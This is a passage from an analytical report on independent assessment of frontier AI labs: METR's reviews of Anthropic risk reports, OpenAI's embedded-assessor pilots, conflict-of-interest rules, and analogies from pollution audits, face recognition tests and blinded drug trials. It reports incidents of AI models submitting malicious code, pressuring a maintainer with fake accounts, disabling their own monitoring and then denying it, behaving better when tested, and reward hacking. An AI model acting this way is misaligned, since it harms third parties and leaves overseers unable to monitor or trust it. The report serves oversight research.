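| Review | Anthropic's claim about the risk | Did METR agree? | Was Anthropic's own evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low but not negligible | yes | yes, with reservations |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible | yes | METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use |
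| April 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | very low | yes | no |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, answered a checklist of assumptions and let METR question key employees. METR also compared the public and private versions and found the redactions justified. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without stating them in its written reasoning. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR's list of issues fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. Such revisions improve the final report, but its readers can't see what it looked like before the outside review.

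METR handled this differently the following year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it published separate reviews of the report's original and revised versions and recommended the first review to readers. In its summary, METR (2026) identifies the main disagreement as whether Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it suspects a test, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

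The table shows that METR relied more on outside evidence in each successive review, though the last review concerns a different risk. All three reviews started from Anthropic's written argument. METR could find weak steps in that argument, but Anthropic had chosen the question and gathered most of the evidence.

### How Anthropic judged later models

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. Models now meet it if they could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Replacing the entire staff is much harder than replacing one junior employee.

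For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the five, but this time it published the answers without doing so. The first answers were similar for the two models, at 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, but a reader comparing 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 with 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview would see a sharp rise in concern.

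Anthropic also measured whether its models were improving faster than before. The recent pace was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one on its own index of benchmark scores, depending on where it split the trend. A doubling of the pace counts towards the threshold only if AI caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this finding its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, and it gave external reviewers more detail.

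When employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery on its own, Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was smaller than first thought or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, which is also the problem with the five follow-ups on Opus 4.6.

Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of research, which also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the meaning of the fourfold figure was unclear.

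The decision ultimately rested on a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible. In May it judged Claude Opus 4.8 largely by comparison, concluding that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In September it again placed a model, Fable 5.1, well below its researchers, and added that METR's testing was consistent with this.

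Anthropic sometimes reaches verdicts that go against its own interests. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Who decides that a threshold is met

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the research threshold as met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. The measures it lists for that threshold include outside review of Anthropic's risk reports by at least one disinterested expert party. Anthropic's own judgment therefore partly determines when it must get an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so for the August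 report. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Other developers have published less about how they decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

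These policies are beginning to have legal force. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a safeguard applies only once the developer determines that a model has reached the threshold, a regulator would have to show that the determination was wrong, using evidence that the developer mostly holds.

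## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator could more easily challenge a developer's verdict if an outsider had already seen the evidence. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to non-public material. By December, METR had finished an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic that began before these promises, and OpenAI had announced pilots with four organisations. The companies still have a lot of influence over what assessors can see and how much of the evidence they can publish.

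### What the companies promised in September

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Anthropic said it would set up a programme for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The promises followed an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

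Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model, and no test of the finished model would reveal a gap in that monitoring.

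More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. The signatories want assessors to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff and to be free to publish after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy.

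OpenAI published its own list four days later, with four areas for assessors to study and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish. Fixing a dangerous fault before describing it in public is sensible. But if assessors publish only the result after the fix, readers will not learn how well the company's own checks worked.

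### The dispute over publication

In private, the companies wanted more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the assessors and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

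The fear is reasonable, since a training method that makes a model dangerous may also make it good. One of Reuters' sources said such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. But the proposed ban would make comparison harder, because an assessor who sees only one company cannot easily tell whether its error rate is unusual, or whether two companies count the same behaviour differently.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

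METR's staff spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

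METR defined acceleration as the recent rate at which Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, divided by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If a score had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and now rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, a version of Epoch AI's index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
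|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim. Unlike well-specified tasks, much research has no answer that a program can check.

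METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

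That table shows readers which parts they have to take on trust, but they still cannot judge the redacted evidence for themselves. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have read it differently.

### Whether Anthropic had reached a doubling

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because one way to reach Anthropic's research threshold is for AI to roughly double the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

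*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

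METR published its review of that report on the same day as its own assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its review of the February staff survey, METR had mostly objected to weak evidence. This time it questioned the label itself, which it could do because it had read both versions.

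The label also depends on how much of the acceleration one credits to AI. If 80% of the increase came from AI, a total pace of 1.9 times would mean about 1.7 times from AI alone. The 95% interval for the total, 1.5 to 2.8, would become 1.4 to 2.4. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether 1.7 counts as "roughly doubled", which the wording leaves open.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Goodfire studies how AI models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave.

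| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | selected models from different stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | model internals |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | versions of the model from that run, records of its training, testing and monitoring |
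| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts |

The assessors differ in how freely they can choose their questions. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run and the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claims are close to questions Apollo was already studying, partly in joint research with OpenAI.

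Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training runs, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Finding faults for a developer is useful, but an assessor that works mainly for the company's researchers does less to inform outsiders.

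Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or after establishing it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true account when there is no other evidence for it.

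Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

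Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the pledge and had instead presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he thought they plausibly did.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests

Of the four pilots, Transluce's is the most relevant to who checks the deployer's own grading. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect when a model deceives people, manipulates them or engages in reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A model can get a good safety score because it behaves well or because the test misses its bad behaviour, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which.

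Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can review selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may also run some of their own tests on the models.

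The transcripts could be especially valuable because they may allow an estimate of recall. Suppose one of OpenAI's tests flags 40 of 10,000 transcripts as deceptive, all correctly. Transluce reads 500 of the other 9,960, chosen at random, and finds deception in five, or 1%. This suggests that the test missed about 100 cases and caught only 40 of 140, or 29%. OpenAI could not have estimated this from the 40 flagged transcripts alone. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five missed cases, and recall could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 55%.

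For such an estimate to mean much, Transluce would have to draw the sample itself, or at least know how OpenAI drew it. Transluce would also need its own definition of deception. If a model reports that it ran a check when it didn't, one reader might call that a lie and another a mistake. An assessor who adopts OpenAI's definition can find cases the test missed, but not whole categories the definition leaves out.

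OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two have agreed. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays no fee to Transluce or its staff, but covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace.

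Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Suppose OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 40% in an internal one. The public report could include the first figure but not the second, though Transluce could perhaps add a warning that restrictions had affected its conclusions. Yet Apollo's main argument for embedding assessors was that serious problems can arise before a model is released.

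The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, but it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the foundation's board, so no one outside the OpenAI organisations makes the final decision on a dispute.

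According to its *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter. The pilot meets some of the letter's conditions but falls well short of others.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| No reward that depends on the findings | no payment |
| Direct communication with the board | access to a board committee, which gets the full report |
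| Redactions only to protect listed interests, for a limited time | redactions of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Access equal to highly privileged employees | selected tests and a handful of models |
| Protection from retaliation, and secure funding | can publicise refusals; OpenAI controls further access |

The largest gap is in access, which Transluce describes as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce calls the pilot a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027.

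### What counts as an incident

Assessors who look for past misbehaviour also need labels. People may agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it was an attack, a mistake or an effect of the test setup.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

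These descriptions are compatible, but they would lead to different records of the incident, because a register of harm would leave it out and a register of misconduct would put it near the top. Both organisations also had a part in the event they described, since the institute had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic's wording was nevertheless hardly lenient towards its own product.

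Besides choosing a label, the institute tested an innocent explanation for the attacks, that the model thought the target was part of an exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results could reflect better behaviour or a greater tendency to recognise a test.

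OpenAI faced a similar question about two of its own cases in October. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their task too hard, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but it explains the false denial less well.

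One of Apollo's findings could depend on the label for those two cases. If they count as subversion, the claim that models have not attempted it during internal use is already false for the models involved, but if they count as over-persistence, they don't contradict it. Apollo will therefore need to define subversion before looking at the cases and show readers the definition.

Outsiders have also begun to examine incidents directly. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved, reasoned and worked together. An investigator who can read the agents' reasoning has more evidence than the developer's summary alone, though the developer may still hold most of the records.

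### AEF-1 and its conflict-of-interest rules

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. METR used AEF-1 for its report on the risks inside four developers. The standard bars the company being evaluated from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor.

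In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argued that the forum's twelve members are too close to the industry to count as independent. By his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organisation. He compared this to oil companies paying for their own environmental inspectors through a foundation. People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in response, which he then criticised in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

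| AEF-1 rule | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time | recent jobs, past consulting, job offers | one METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic |
| The company must not control the evaluator | control by a competitor | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |

The first gap is hard to defend. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and similar look-back periods are routine elsewhere. The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic worked on METR's November assessment, yet METR could accurately answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than that question required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers job talks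 too, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict, much as a developer decides what counts as harm.

The Goodfire example is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

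The forum acknowledges in its letter that its conditions are incomplete and that far more work is needed. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could cover some of what AEF-1's checklist leaves out. METR's own policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, has a broader test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

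Bak-Coleman's evidence shows ties but doesn't show that they altered any findings. In its November review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which an evaluator eager to please would have avoided doing. But one unwelcome finding doesn't rule out softer pressure, particularly over access. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so it may be writing up its findings on OpenAI while the two are still settling the details of the next assessment.

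## Separating the grader from the graded: pollution audits, face recognition and drug trials

Transluce depends on OpenAI for access to the tests it is checking. Other fields have made graders less dependent on those they grade. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software and keeps the test images itself. Many drug trials use blinding, so the people who label the outcomes do not know which patients received the drug.

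### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as large platforms do under the Digital Services Act. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

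Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the usual system. The new rules had four parts:

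1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

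Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, where the auditors did not expect these checks. The table below is calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
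| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, the clearest sign that auditors were inventing readings came from dust, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Under the new rules the auditors' figure fell to 39%, still well above the colleges' 14%, so some false reporting continued.

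Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. But the share of readings within the limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times.

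The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### What the experiment tested

Payment distinguishes the Gujarat case from the other two, but the experiment introduced all its changes together, so it did not test payment alone. Two findings give weaker evidence about the separate changes. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the usual system. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system if a college had recently checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues think higher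 pay would have done little without monitoring, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

The legal limit stayed fixed throughout, and anyone with the right equipment could repeat a measurement. The experiment shows how to get honest measurements against an existing definition, but not how to choose the definition. If the plants could have raised the dust limit from 150 milligrams to 300, honest auditors would have reported more compliance even with just as much dust in the air. Duflo and colleagues considered whether the authorities had set the limits at levels the plants could just meet. The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit, which counts against that explanation.

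Gujarat made the reforms permanent. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the economists' research network J-PAL, adds that software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot choose them either. Plants still pay for their audits, but a plant has little hold over its auditor if it can't choose the auditor or change the fee.

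India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules, while leaving fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's is final, so the government still decides the label.

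### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST tests vendors' face recognition software itself, so it does not need to trust their accuracy figures. A developer fits its program to an interface that NIST publishes, checks that it runs correctly, and sends NIST an encrypted copy. NIST then runs the program on photographs of people whose identities it knows. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a report on software submitted in November 2018, explains that the programs arrive as "black-box" files, so NIST can't describe how they work. It publishes their results beside the developers' names.

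Because NIST keeps the test images, a vendor can't train on them or look up the answers, as OpenAI could have done with most of FrontierMath. A vendor could still learn something by submitting many versions and comparing their scores. NIST limits this by accepting only one submission from each developer every four months in its main tests.

NIST also uses the same error measures for every vendor. In the one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST compares false non-match rates at a set false match rate, such as one in a million.

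Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported results from March 2026 for more than 350 algorithms. At one false match per million, Iris ID's algorithm rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person, which ranked it 112th.

Vendors can still choose which results to advertise. In the same update, an algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth on one set of police mugshots, but 14th in a category where one photograph shows the head turned by at least 45 degrees. ROC (2025) had promoted its results from an earlier round by calling itself the leading American-made option, which leaves out foreign competitors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in NIST's one-to-many test, in which the software searches a database for a face. These claims may all be true, and buyers can find the results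 that advertisements omit because NIST publishes them.

An independent grader's answer key can still contain errors. NIST (2021) reported that it had corrected for unsuitable test images, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the intended person. The correction lowered the rate of missed matches for every algorithm. OpenAI's first revision of SWE-bench also raised scores, including that of its own model, whereas NIST had no product in the ranking it corrected.

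### What the test can't show about the street

A street camera system compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, so software with a low error rate on pairs of photographs can still produce many false alerts. Suppose the list has 10,000 faces and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. If the errors are independent, each passer-by who is not on the list has about a 1% chance of matching someone on it. A crowd of 30,000 would set off roughly 300 false alerts. To reduce that number, the police would need a stricter threshold, which would also miss more true matches.

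The one-to-many test measures this kind of search directly. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026) reports that new participants must now first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test. Future results may therefore reveal less about the weakest products on the market.

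NIST has used video to test face recognition in conditions closer to those on the street. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* used footage of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, in places such as a sports arena and a passenger concourse. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* added outdoor footage, cameras mounted high up and distances of more than 300 metres. According to slides from NIST, deliberate evasion was outside the scope, so the results don't show how well the software finds someone trying to hide from it.

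Even realistic footage can't reproduce a police operation. NIST acknowledges that uses of face recognition differ in how likely a person is to be in the database, whether someone reviews the matches and how serious a mistake would be. In London's early trials, the outcome also depended on which alerts officers believed. The programs in the 2018 round were mostly prototypes from commercial laboratories, so a police force may not be buying exactly what NIST tested.

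A laboratory is better than the street for comparing face recognition across demographic groups, because it can test enough known faces from each group. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that performance still differed between groups in September's results. A street operation with only a handful of false alerts could not have shown this reliably.

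### Blinded committees in drug trials

NIST can check whether two photographs show the same person, but a doctor may have to use judgement to decide whether a patient had a minor stroke. The systematic review *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. Doctors at each hospital first assess their own patients. They then send some or all of their evidence, such as brain scans or video, to a central committee of experts, who make a second assessment without knowing which treatment each patient received. In most trials that have such a committee, the analysis uses the committee's label instead of the hospital's.

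Assessors who know which patients received the drug can create an apparent effect even if they make no more errors overall. Suppose a trial of a useless drug has two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have a stroke.

| | Strokes recorded with the drug | Strokes recorded with placebo | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors miss 20 in each group | 80 | 80 | none |
| Unblinded assessors miss 30 with the drug and 10 with placebo | 70 | 90 | 22% fewer strokes |

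The assessors miss 40 strokes in both rows, so their recall is 80% in each. Only the unblinded assessors make the drug look effective, because their mistakes depend on the treatment. Blinding prevents this even if the drug's maker pays the assessors, since people who can't tell which patients took the drug can't favour it.

*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* summarises earlier reviews, which found that unblinded assessment can exaggerate a treatment's effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

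Adding a central committee usually makes much less difference. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone* cites a Cochrane review of 47 randomised trials, which found that committees and hospital assessors produced the same estimates of treatment effects on average. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reports that the committee's labels also did not substantially change the main results of the POINT trial, which compared clopidogrel plus aspirin with placebo plus aspirin in 4,881 patients.

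The average over 47 trials is good evidence that a second set of labels often adds little, but it does not contradict the evidence for blinding. If the hospital doctors don't know who received the drug, they can't favour it, so a blinded committee has no such bias to remove. The committee can still correct ordinary mistakes, but Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, found that central assessors help only if they misclassify fewer cases than the hospital's own assessors.

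A committee that judges outcomes matters more when hospital staff know which treatment each patient received. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* examines this in MR CLEAN, an open trial of a procedure that treats strokes from inside the blood vessel. It recommends considering whether a central assessor is less likely than hospital staff to find out the treatment. Organisers can test the blinding by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. In a trial with two groups, the assessors should not be right significantly more than half the time.

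Committees can also matter when the outcome is hard to define. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that committees' and investigators' labels gave similar treatment effects for deaths from cardiovascular causes. The labels agreed less well on hospital stays for heart failure, where doctors have to decide why a patient was admitted. A committee that reviews only the cases hospitals report can improve precision by removing false ones, but it can't add cases the hospitals missed. It may also lower recall by rejecting real cases because the paperwork is incomplete.

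In one trial, PARAGON-HF, the choice of labels affected the conclusion. The result was borderline with the committee's labels but nominally positive with the hospital doctors' labels, and also when experts reassessed the cases using less stringent criteria that allowed for degrees of probability. Blinding could keep the committee from favouring the treatment, but someone still had to decide how much evidence was needed to count a hospital stay as heart failure.

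## What independent definition of labels would require for frontier models

People who judge whether an AI model has deceived a user will sometimes disagree, as the doctors in PARAGON-HF did about heart failure. At present, the developer usually settles the matter by writing the test.

To measure how often a model deceives its users, an outside body would need a definition of deception, people to apply it, conversations to apply it to, and the freedom to publish the result. A developer that controlled any one of these could still shape the score.

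### Writing the definition

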